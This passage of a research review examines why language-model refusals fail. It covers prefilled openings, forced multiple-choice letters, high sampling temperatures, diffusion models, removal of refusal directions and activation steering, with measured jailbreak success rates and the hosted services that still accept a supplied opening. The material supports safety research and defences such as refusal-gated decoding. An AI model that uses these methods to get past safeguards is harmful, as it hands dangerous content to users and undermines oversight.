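Emptying the reasoning stage also made GPT-OSS worse at other tasks. Its score on a set of mathematics problems, originally 96.2%, fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. It lost an average of 14.8 points on difficult science questions. This general damage probably doesn't explain why the model complied with harmful requests, because its answers to them were long and detailed and required more recall than calculation. Qwen3-Next, which kept its reasoning, lost little or no accuracy in mathematics with most openings.

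Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant of the large models in the main comparison. The most effective general-purpose opening worked on about 32% of requests. An opening tailored to the way this model usually reasons worked on 54.8%, and cutting the reasoning short afterwards raised the rate to 83.8%. A tailored opening also worked on 92.2% of requests with the larger GPT-OSS model. That model still produced reasoning and lost only 4.8 points in mathematics. Both models resisted general-purpose text in their reasoning much better than text resembling their own.

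Comparison with models that have had their refusals removed helps to separate resistance from inability. Struppek and colleagues edited the weights of three models in this way and tested them with five attempts per request and no prefill. The edited Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78.2% of the requests. The original reached 32% with five versions of its best general-purpose opening, and most of that gap is probably real resistance. But when success with any strategy counted, the original reached 75%, close to the edited model's result. For much of the remaining 25% of requests, the original may therefore have given answers that were too weak for two strict judges, although it had 115 attempts and the edited model only five.

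Prefilled models did not always comply fully either. Another language model compared the best answers from the prefilled and edited versions for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the edited version's answer higher in 92.2% of cases for Qwen3-Next Thinking and 85.8% for the version without reasoning. For GPT-OSS, it rated the prefilled model's answer higher in 86.9% of cases. The prefill seems to have produced nearly the best answers GPT-OSS could give. With the Qwen models, it seems that either something still limited their answers or the unfamiliar opening made them write less well.

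### Recognising harm and acting on it

The request comes before the answer, so the model's activations over the request are the same whether the model goes on to write "I cannot" or someone supplies "Sure" as the first word. If those activations contain a representation of harm when the model refuses, they contain the same one when it complies. A 99% success rate therefore does not show that the model fails to recognise the request as harmful.

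An agreeable opening can change whether later positions use the information that the request is harmful. The opening may outweigh that information, prevent it from reaching the next-token scores, or put the model in a situation where training never linked harm to refusal. All three would produce the same harmful answer, so telling them apart takes experiments that change the activations directly.

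Some behaviour in the FAR.AI study also suggests that a model still has the information it needs to refuse. A model that refuses in its final answer after writing dangerous instructions in its reasoning can evidently still tell that the request calls for a refusal. GPT-OSS could still explain why a request was not allowed after the researchers had written the start of its reasoning. Neither observation shows that this holds for every model and every request.

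High rates are good evidence for the narrower conclusion that, in these models and without other safeguards, refusal depends heavily on how the answer or the reasoning begins. The comparison with the edited models supports this, because once a suitable opening was found, changing a few words had about as much effect as removing refusal from the weights. The qualification about other safeguards matters because people who run a downloaded model, unlike users of a hosted model, can switch off any filters that came with it.

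### Which hosted services still accept a supplied opening

Supplying the first words of an answer can change the model's own probabilities without affecting a separate classifier. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs with separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the response to a declined request is marked as a refusal and includes the relevant policy area.

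Anthropic's restriction on prefilling began on February 5, 2026, with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which does not support it, according to the company's *Claude Platform release notes*. Earlier models already lacked support for prefilling in extended thinking mode, in which a model reasons before answering. Anthropic's stated reason is that models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary, and it does not present the change as a safety measure. Programmers can still place messages in the model's name earlier in a conversation.

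Because thinking is always on in Opus 5.5, outsiders cannot skip its reasoning as the FAR.AI researchers did with GPT-OSS. The prefilling restriction also seems to apply when another company provides access to Claude. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn describes getting an error that Claude Opus 4.7 does not support prefilling. The post is on the forum of Databricks, a data and AI company.

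Some other services do accept a supplied opening. LiteLLM is a library that connects programs to many AI providers, and its manual page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as accepting one. The page does not distinguish between Anthropic's models, but only the older Claude models still do.

Anthropic is also retiring the older Claude models. It scheduled Claude Sonnet 4, whose refusals weakened when 2,500 tokens were supplied, for retirement in June 2026 and retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August. Researchers can apply for continued access to Opus 4.1, but the public can no longer repeat prefilling experiments on it through Anthropic's service.

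## Refusals lost to answer formats, sampling and writing order

Ordinary settings can accidentally change how an answer begins, as researchers do deliberately when they ban words or supply an opening. An exam question may call for a single letter, or the software may choose tokens so randomly that the answer doesn't begin with the likely refusal. Some newer models don't write from left to right, so researchers can use them to test whether early words matter because the model writes them first.

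### Questions that require a letter

Tests of hazardous knowledge often use multiple choice. Epifantsev and colleagues converted all 3,668 questions in one such benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), into open questions by removing the four options. Llama-3.1-8B responded to each open question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times. Llama refused in 10% of its responses and Qwen in 1.3%.

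The researchers then gave the models the original questions with an instruction to output only a letter, and recorded the most likely first token. It was almost always A, B, C or D, even for questions that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open attempts. Llama also chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on ones it had never refused, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the refusals. Because the test recorded only the first token, it would miss any objection a model added after its letter.

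The change depended on the instruction to answer with a letter, not just on the options. One test used 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly with a letter. The probability of "I", which opens nearly all of Llama's refusals, was about 0.5 with the options alone and about 0.05 when the instruction was added. Three wordings of the instruction had much the same effect. The instruction changes what Llama is likely to write at the point where it normally starts a refusal, without banning a word or writing one for the model.

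To find out where in the network this happens, the researchers used a tuned lens, a small conversion trained for each layer that estimates the final token probabilities from that layer's activations. With open questions, the probability of Llama's refusal token rose gradually from about layer 11, and rose higher for the questions Llama mostly refused. With multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while that of the refusal token stayed near zero throughout. In Qwen, the jump came between layers 22 and 25.

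The researchers trained a separate lens for each format. A lens trained only on prompts answered with a letter may learn to predict letters in general and hide a weak refusal signal, so the flat line does not rule one out.

Another measurement, which does not depend on the lens, compares the model's activations with the refusal direction, a single direction in activation space whose strength correlates with refusing. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. At layer 11, the questions Llama mostly refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form. Harmless questions scored about 0.03, so by this measure the multiple-choice versions were almost the same as harmless questions. A reference set of harmful requests scored much higher, at 0.34, perhaps because the researchers had derived the direction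 from a different kind of request than these questions.

These measurements show only that the format and the weaker refusal signal are correlated, so Epifantsev and colleagues also intervened on the model. They identified the attention heads (components that carry information between token positions) that contributed most to the logits of the answer letters. When they switched off ten of these heads, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and that of the refusal token rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little.

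The refusal token became six times as likely, but its probability was still far below the 0.5 that Llama showed without the letter instruction. The increase may simply have come from lowering the logits of the letters, which raises the probability of every other token, just as a ban would. Switching off random heads does not control for this, because it left the letters about as likely as before. The experiment therefore shows that letters and refusals compete for the same position, but not that these heads also suppress refusal in another way.

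The results for Qwen are weaker. Its similarity to the refusal direction was near zero in both formats, and the two groups of refused questions contained only 40 and 27 items. When the researchers switched off its answer-selecting heads, the answer letter mostly remained and the refusal token did not return.

A format can also be changed to leave room for a refusal. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested 14 models and found that forced choice often weakened their refusals of harmful requests. Adding an option to refuse cut GPT-4o's harmful answers from 34.3% to 1.3%, so this model could still decline when the format allowed it. The same change cut Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Llama picked the refusal option in 2% of cases, but declined without choosing any listed option in another 33%.

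Chen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful questions in this format. Training on refusals alone made the model refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too. It had apparently learned to associate refusing with the format, much as Kim and Kim's models had associated it with single words. After a run with 210 refusals and 210 harmless questions, the rate of harmful answers on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65% to 0%, and the model refused none of 60 harmless ones.

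A multiple-choice score on WMDP therefore measures what a model knows. The score, whether high or low, does not show whether the model would refuse the same questions in ordinary use. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting an open-ended test alongside any such score.

### Temperature and missed openings

Even when the format leaves a model free to decline, random sampling can produce an answer that doesn't start with a refusal. A high temperature makes this more likely because it shrinks the gaps between logits, which evens out the probabilities. In the earlier toy model with six possible openings, "Sure" and "Here" had a combined probability of 1.6% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, this rises to 9.0%. Someone who asks ten times then has a 61% chance of getting at least one of these openings, up from 15%. Unlike a ban, a high temperature leaves all the refusal openings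 available and doesn't change which opening is most likely.

According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing settings such as temperature could substantially raise the share of harmful answers from open models. Later results at ordinary temperatures are less alarming. Larsen (*The Instability of Safety*, 2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times each at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

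The label varied among the five answers for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and 19.4% at temperature 1. Yet the models complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that some of the high-temperature answers may have been too incoherent to count as compliance. Sampling can also produce refusals, because a model whose most likely opening is "Sure" will sometimes begin with "I cannot" instead.

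Answers can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token ranks highest. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 154 requests (17.6%), and for 9 of those the judge gave the identical texts differing labels. Labels were unstable for 89% of 112 copyright requests, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. Much of the instability may therefore concern requests that the models have no settled way of handling.

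For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. If a test of word bans samples one answer per request, some of this ordinary variation could look like an effect of the ban.

People sometimes raise the temperature above 1 to get more varied stories or several different attempts at a problem. Text used to become incoherent at such settings, but newer sampling methods keep it readable by discarding unlikely tokens. Howard and colleagues tested seven models on 2,650 requests, about half of which called for a refusal, and sampled ten answers to each at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. Three judge models labelled the answers by majority vote, and their label matched the majority label of three human annotators on 45 of 50 answers.

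The researchers sampled ten answers to each request that a model had refused under greedy choice. At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of these answers were still readable refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5 to 38.2% of the requests got at least one readable non-refusal at temperature 2, compared with 3.2 to 17.2% at temperature 1.

This measure can only record losses, because it leaves out requests that a model answers under greedy choice but sometimes refuses under sampling. Across all the harmful requests in one set, Qwen3.8-27B's refusal rate still fell, from 88.3% under greedy choice to 78.7% at temperature 2. In another set, the smallest Gemma 4 model refused 96.0% of harmful requests under greedy choice and 96.1% at temperature 2.

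Howard and colleagues also sorted Qwen2.5-7B's answers by wording, so their study provides evidence about stock phrases. The table covers the harmful requests the model refused under greedy decoding.

| Temperature | Refusal with a stock opening | Refusal in other words | Readable non-refusal | Unreadable or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 23.1% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 61.7% | 32.2% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
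| 2 | 47.3% | 45.2% | 6.2% | 1.2% |

Between temperatures 1 and 2, stock refusals fell by 25 percentage points, but non-refusals rose by only 2. Nearly all of the lost stock refusals were replaced by refusals worded differently, such as a statement that the act is illegal. This model seldom complied when sampling happened to skip the usual opening. A deliberate ban can have a larger effect, because sampling still favours tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and many of those also begin refusals.

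The remedy, refusal-gated decoding, first has the model start a greedy answer. A program compares the text, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the program discards it and samples a new answer at the high temperature. Otherwise, the user gets the greedy refusal. This preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals at temperature 2.

Most ordinary answers stop resembling a refusal within a few tokens, so the check adds little time. For requests that the models did not refuse, it added 2.2 to 4.3% to the median response time, whereas writing a full greedy answer first would have nearly doubled it. A variant that predicts a refusal from the activations at the end of the request added at most 0.5%.

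The method recognises refusals from a list of phrases, so it can miss those worded differently. It missed 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, mostly ones that opened by redirecting the user or objecting to the request. About four fifths of the answers then sampled for those requests were still refusals. The method also preserves mistaken refusals, which direct sampling sometimes turned into answers. On harmless requests, the models gave a proper answer 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points less often than under direct sampling. The method does not stop a model from answering harmful requests that it already answers under greedy choice.

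Howard and colleagues examined 8,512 refusals generated with greedy decoding and found only 31 that began as if the model were complying. In 29 of these, the model declined before giving any of the requested content. The refusals came from seven models, including Qwen3.8 and three versions of Gemma 4, all with reasoning switched off. Even these newer models, then, rarely refuse later in an answer if they have not refused at the start.

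### Models that do not write from left to right

Most language models write an answer from the first token to the last, so experiments on them cannot show whether a refusal has to appear at the start of the text or be written before the rest. In diffusion language models, a token's position and the order in which it is written can differ. Such a model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. On each pass, it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions blank for the next pass. The tokens it keeps influence later predictions on both sides, and it can settle the last word of the answer before the first.

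Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied base and aligned versions of two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. About 97% of aligned LLaDA's safe answers to plain harmful requests used much the same apology. In both aligned models, "sorry" and "can't" most often became the top prediction within the first 8% of passes and the first 8% of positions. Refusals therefore formed early in the process and near the start of the answer, although the models could have begun writing at any position.

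To separate the effect of when a sentence is written from the effect of where it appears, the researchers fixed a short sentence before the first pass and varied its position in a 128-token answer. The sentence either refused the request or agreed to it. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an answer a judge model labelled unsafe.

| Model and inserted sentence | None | At the start | A quarter in | Three quarters in |
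|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 41.9% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA aligned, agreement | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 29.7% |
| Dream aligned, agreement | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% |

At least in LLaDA, a sentence fixed before the rest of the answer was written could change the outcome even when it appeared late in the answer. Its position still mattered a great deal. In Dream, a sentence agreeing to the request had little effect three quarters of the way through, but the same sentence at the start led to unsafe answers for most requests.

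The position of the inserted text may matter partly because an agreement near the end leaves less room for harmful instructions. In one example, aligned LLaDA began with its usual apology and condemned the request, but still gave harmful instructions after the inserted agreement. Wang and colleagues did not test a neutral sentence, so the table does not separate the effect of agreeing or declining from the effect of having any fixed text in the middle of an answer.

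A further experiment varied when the software intervened. At a chosen pass, it fixed "sorry" or "can't" in place if either was the top prediction for any remaining blank. In the base models, this made answers safer when done in the earliest passes and had little effect after the eighth. But fewer blanks remain in later passes, so the weaker effect could partly mean that the software had fewer chances to find a refusal word as the top prediction.

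These results suggest that left-to-right writing doesn't fully explain why the start of an answer matters. Lyu and colleagues' account of imitation training depends on later words being easy to predict from earlier ones. A diffusion model learns to fill in blanks using the visible words on either side, so the first word should have no such special status. A simpler explanation, that example refusals begin with the apology, could apply to both kinds of model.

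In the diffusion models, too, refusals begin to form and then disappear. In 98% of aligned LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some point the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions. The model kept such a word in only 4.1% of the unsafe answers, compared with 98% of the safe ones. Refusal words stayed likely for an average of 7 consecutive passes in the unsafe answers and 21 in the safe ones. Dream's results were similar.

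The 98% figure probably overstates how often the model came close to refusing, because LLaDA's list of refusal words included "information" and "provide", which also appear in helpful answers. The researchers had removed words that were common in harmless contexts, but they checked this using programming problems, which contain little ordinary prose.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping a refusal word once it has stayed likely for three passes in a row near the start of the answer and outweighs words that signal agreement. On HarmBench requests, this reduced unsafe answers from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% in Dream. Accuracy on school mathematics and sorting news articles hardly changed. Neither task includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the ones this method is most likely to make a model refuse by mistake.

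## What happens inside the model when the refusal disappears

Researchers who run a model themselves can read its activations to see whether it represents a request as harmful, even when it complies. They can also change those activations to see whether the answer changes.

### Reading activations and changing them

The activations at one position and layer form a long list of numbers, or vector, *h*. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

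$$P(\text{harmful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

To build one, a researcher records the activations for requests labelled harmful or harmless, then fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to those labels. Suppose *h* had only two numbers and the fit gave *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. A request with activations (3, 1) would get a sum of 4 and a probability of 98%, while one with activations (0.5, 1) would get a sum of −1 and a probability of 27%.

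Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe's high AUC shows that information about harm can be easily extracted from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The researcher chose the probe's weights, and no later layer has to compute a similar weighted sum. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies harm in its training examples, such as violent vocabulary or the phrasing of one benchmark.

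A causal intervention tests whether the information matters by changing the activations while the model is running. Many such experiments use a direction, which is the average activation over one group of requests minus the average over another:

$$d=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding a multiple of *d* makes the activations more like those for a typical harmful request. If the model then refuses more often, the change affected refusal. But any large disturbance can interrupt what a model is writing, so the experiment needs a control, usually a random vector of the same length. A token ban uses a matched list of unrelated words for the same purpose.

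### What a prefill leaves intact

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, used both methods to study prefilling. The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused all 100 harmful requests when it wrote freely, but only 3 when Kwon began its reply with a few agreeable words. The probe, which read the activations at the last token of the prompt, gave an average score of 0.975 for the harmful requests that the model answered under the prefill and 0.055 for harmless requests.

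Kwon acknowledges that the prefill could not have lowered the first score, because the model processes the request before the answer. The experiment did establish that the model represented these requests as clearly harmful from the start, so a failure to recognize harm does not explain why it complied.

Other models showed the same combination of a strong harm reading and lost refusals:

| Model | Refused without a prefill | Refused with a prefill | Probe AUC |
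|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 1.000 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.990 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% | 1.00 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% | 1.00 |

These AUCs come from an easy comparison between one benchmark of harmful requests and a set of ordinary instructions. Kwon also tried the Qwen2.5-1.5B probe on harmful questions from a different source and on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The average score was 0.49 for the harmful questions and 0.21 for the harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.79. The probe was therefore responding to more than alarming words, but it depended partly on the phrasing of the original benchmark's requests. Within that benchmark, alarming words made almost no difference to the score.

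The harm signal still had some influence when the prefill was weaker. When Kwon supplied an opening that only acknowledged the request, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. It was more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores, which predicted its choice with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. Request length and the number of alarming words predicted almost nothing. With only 70 requests, differences in topic or severity could explain part of this result, but it fits the idea that the model still responds to the harm signal and that the fully agreeable opening outweighs it.

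### Bringing the refusal back

If the signal is intact but outweighed, strengthening it might bring the refusal back. Kwon added the harm direction to the activations over the supplied words and the start of the answer, and refusals rose from at most 7% to 48%. Random vectors of the same length produced refusals 14% of the time on average, but individual vectors ranged from 0 to 60%, so any single one would have been a poor control. In a repeat that computed the direction from 200 requests and tested it on 100 others, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

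Another intervention had a larger effect but failed its control. Replacing the entire activation at the start of the answer with the average for harmful requests brought back every refusal, but so did replacing it with the average for harmless ones. Any interruption at that point was enough to make the model refuse again.

Kwon then varied where the harm signal was added within a window of the supplied words and the next 18 tokens. Adding it over the first half of the window produced 42% refusals, about the same as adding it over the whole window (41%). Adding it over the second half produced only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at a single position at the start of the answer produced 9%.

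The experiment shows that the effect extends beyond the first token. It does not compare the beginning of a full answer with its end, because this window is short and its second half begins about eight tokens after the supplied words. The signal also had to cover the supplied words. When Kwon added it only to the tokens the model wrote, refusals stayed at or below 3%.

The more an opening committed the model to helping, the harder it was to reverse. At the same strength, the harm signal produced refusals 86% of the time after a one-word opening, but only 6 to 12% of the time after a long opening that promised detailed help.

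A different intervention worked better. For 260 requests, Kwon averaged the model's activations early in the answer, once without a prefill, when the model was refusing, and once with a prefill, when it was complying. Kwon then subtracted the complying average from the refusing one and added the resulting vector to the activations early in the answers to 100 new requests. Refusals rose from about 0 to 74%, while a random vector of the same length produced none. On Phi-3-mini, the refusal rate was 69% with the difference vector and 2% with a random one.

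The transferred state includes whatever differs between a model writing an apology and one writing instructions, so it may partly just push the model towards apologetic words. Such a push alone should also have made the model refuse harmless requests, but with the same opening supplied, transferring the state raised those refusals only from 12% to 18%. The model's response therefore still depended on the user's request.

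In all of these tests, the supplied words stayed in the answer. A model can still decline after an agreeable opening if its internal state changes early enough.

### Why the opening keeps its hold

An agreeable opening might overcome a refusal by switching off a mechanism that safety training had created, or the model might simply continue the text as any language model would. Kwon tried to separate these explanations by interfering with attention, which carries information between token positions. The intervention stopped the first few generated tokens from attending directly to the supplied words and spread that attention over the rest of the text.

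Cutting attention to the opening early in the answer raised refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3% to 24%. In a control that removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt, refusals stayed at 1%. Making the same cut later in the answer had no effect. The early cut also reduced the share of answers with harmful content from 51% to 18%, so many answers became harmless without turning into recognisable refusals.

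Kwon repeated the test on the base version of the same model, which had no trained refusal for the opening to suppress. The early cut still reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the early cut reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%, while the control reduced it only to 66%. The opening kept the base models on the harmful answer in much the same way as it did the aligned model.

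This is good evidence that the effect comes mostly from ordinary text continuation. Qi and colleagues found the same tendency in base models, which kept declining once given a refusal opening. In another of Kwon's tests, the model also seems to have continued whatever the opening had started. When the supplied words introduced a poem, it almost never refused the harmful requests, but none of its answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% after the usual agreeable opening.

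Safety training still had an effect after the cut. As compliant words became less likely, refusal words gained about eight times as large a share of the freed probability in the aligned model as in the base model. Kwon could not determine whether the opening had been suppressing an active refusal mechanism or refusal was the aligned model's next most likely response.

The attention test also does not explain why the model starts to comply. The model computes its first new token from the activations at the last supplied word, and cutting attention does not alter those activations. Even after the cut, 76% of answers contained no refusal, perhaps because the model's own first words were already agreeable.

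Kwon, working alone, ran the full set of experiments only on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. At 7 billion parameters, the prefill was less effective on the aligned model. Cutting attention at that size did not clearly bring refusals back, although it still affected harmful content. The size of the effect in the strongest current models is unknown.

Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a closer reading of 50 prefilled answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 45 of the 48 non-refusals were harmful, so the loss of refusal under the prefill was real. In the experiments that restored the harm signal, many of the remaining non-refusals were evasive and contained nothing usable, so the phrase search probably understated how much safer the model had become.

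### One direction or several

Kwon's results concern when a refusal forms. Other researchers have studied whether refusal has a single internal form that they can find and change.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they identified a single refusal direction from the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

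Even without the refusal direction, the Llama-2 models resisted some harmful requests, especially when given Meta's system prompt, a standing set of instructions that included safety guidelines. With this prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests and the 70-billion-parameter model to 4.4%. Without it, the figures were 79.9% and 62.9%. The direction was therefore not the only thing that could keep these models from giving harmful answers.

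Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline. Some requests were dangerous, while others lacked necessary information or asked for something a chatbot cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, each set had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were almost unrelated.

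Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The directions differed mainly in how they made it refuse, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing details or deflecting. Without the safety direction, the model rarely refused on safety grounds, but it still declined 30 to 50% of several other kinds of request. These results may help explain how a model can reword a refusal under a token ban, since it has internal patterns for more than one way of declining, but Joad and colleagues did not test this.

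The effect of removing a refusal direction also depends on the model family. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed a single refusal direction from each model and tested the model on harmful requests that had not been used to find that direction. Refusals fell from 57.5% to 0% in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to 0% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's accuracy at judging whether actions were right or wrong also fell, from 75% to 60% on 48 moral scenarios, while removing random directions barely changed it. In Llama, refusal seems to share part of its internal representation with moral judgement.

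GPT-OSS-20B is the clearest exception to the 2024 result. Reblitz-Richardson tried removing directions taken from three places. Removing the one from the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing the one from the last token of the reasoning turned none. Removing the third, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88% of refusals, but only because the model's text became incoherent. Counting missing refusals without reading the answers would have made this third removal look like a success.

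Refusal that is spread over many directions can still be easy to overcome by other means. GPT-OSS had no single direction that controlled refusal, but when its reasoning was left empty, at least one of the response openings supplied by Struppek and colleagues got the model to comply with nearly every harmful request. Its refusal still depended on where in the response it could decline.

Kwon found a similar contrast in a much smaller model. For the 70 requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes refused and sometimes answered under the weaker opening, the best single direction predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.73. A probe that could combine many directions reached about 0.85. Combining directions did not improve prediction for SmolLM2, so whether it refuses may depend on one direction. It also refused least often of the models to begin with.

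### Which parts of the network produce refusal

Many components may contribute to refusal even where one direction controls it. Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal in OLMo-3 to individual attention heads. The largest contributor supplied 11.7% of the heads' total, the top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 to reach 80%. Removing any one head leaves most of the signal in place, but removing the direction erases the heads' combined effect. Kwon switched off each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and the refusal rate never fell.

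Besides attention, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared attention and MLPs by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model that complied with harmful requests. It used two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

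In the larger test, copying all the MLP weights made the receiving model refuse 61 of 100 harmful requests, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. Copying the MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests.

Zong and colleagues then copied MLP weights four layers at a time. Layers 8 to 11, about a third of the way through the network, ranked first in all six combinations of model pair and test set. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because in one combination no block of layers produced any refusals by itself, and in another several blocks tied, so the choice depended on a second criterion that counted other kinds of safe answer. In the test with 100 requests, copying layers 8 to 11 produced more refusals than copying any other block, but only 13. These layers may be the most important single block, but they do not contain all of the refusal behaviour.

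The blocks also interacted. On the same 100 requests, six of the seven blocks together produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced the total to 61. On a set of 30, the total fell from 24 to 19. If each block contributed a fixed amount of safety, adding one would never make the model refuse less.

Another method points to later layers. Weng and colleagues estimated how much each attention or MLP update raised the scores of refusal words relative to compliant ones, and compared the results for harmful and harmless requests. They examined 18 pairs of base and aligned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive MLP contribution in the base models and 64% in the aligned models.

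Both findings can be right. Weights in the middle of the network may produce a signal that later layers turn into refusal words. A receiving model in Zong and colleagues' experiments could already write a refusal, so it may have needed only the signal from the middle layers. Weng and colleagues' measure also depends on a list of words, so it is better at locating the choice of refusal words than whatever led the model to decline.

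The findings conflict more directly on how much attention contributes to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson attributed only 38% of the refusal signal in OLMo-3 to MLPs, whereas Weng and colleagues found that MLPs contributed more than attention in every aligned model they measured. The two studies used different models and defined the signal differently, one by an internal direction and the other by the scores of particular words.

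Findings about the inside of one model may not apply to another, even one trained on the same data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to small base models from 75 separate pretraining runs. They then recorded how often each jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, succeeded. Two copies of one base model that saw the safety examples in different orders had almost the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. For models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811.

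Chang and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat details found in one trained model as properties of its whole family. But they measured behaviour, not activations, so it does not show that refusal forms in different layers from one run to the next.

### Refusal in written reasoning

A reasoning model can also express a refusal in the text it writes before answering. Once the model has written that a request is dangerous, that sentence can influence every later token. An intervention on the activations then has to counteract that influence.

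Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to separate the effects of activations and written reasoning on refusal in an 8-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. They used 100 harmful requests, all of which the model normally refused. They steered the activations away from refusal in some conditions, and varied which reasoning was in the model's context when it wrote the final answer.

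| Reasoning before the answer | Activations steered | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original reasoning | No | 0% |
| The model's original reasoning | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| New reasoning, written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| New reasoning, written under steering | No | 48% |

The model still refused most requests under steering when its original reasoning was kept. When it could write new reasoning under the same steering, it almost always complied. To isolate the effect of the text, the researchers kept the new reasoning but stopped steering the activations (last row). The model then complied with about half of the requests, so the text alone had a large effect, though a smaller one than the text and the steering together.

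The 70% figure is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues do not report how often the model complied without reasoning or steering. Some of the rise from 39% to 70% could come from skipping the reasoning stage itself rather than from the loss of text that opposed the steering.

Yang and colleagues also did not test which parts of the reasoning mattered. They noticed that the original reasoning tended to stress ethical objections and that the reasoning written under steering tended to leave them out, but only by reading examples. They relied on an automated safety classifier because a phrase search found only 36% of the refusals in a check against 50 human-labelled answers.

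The content of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning also affects whether it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with supplied arguments for or against complying. When this text described harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all 7. When it excused harmful requests, the model complied with 6 of 10, and with 5 of the same 10 in a repeat. The samples are tiny, but the changes in both directions show that the model's decision was not final at the end of the prompt.

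In other reasoning models, the refusal seems to arise only when the answer begins. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, Weng and colleagues could detect harmfulness from the activations throughout the reasoning, although less clearly in the middle. The MLPs contributed little to the scores of refusal words during the reasoning, but much more just before the first word of the answer. The same jump occurred when the researchers turned reasoning off.

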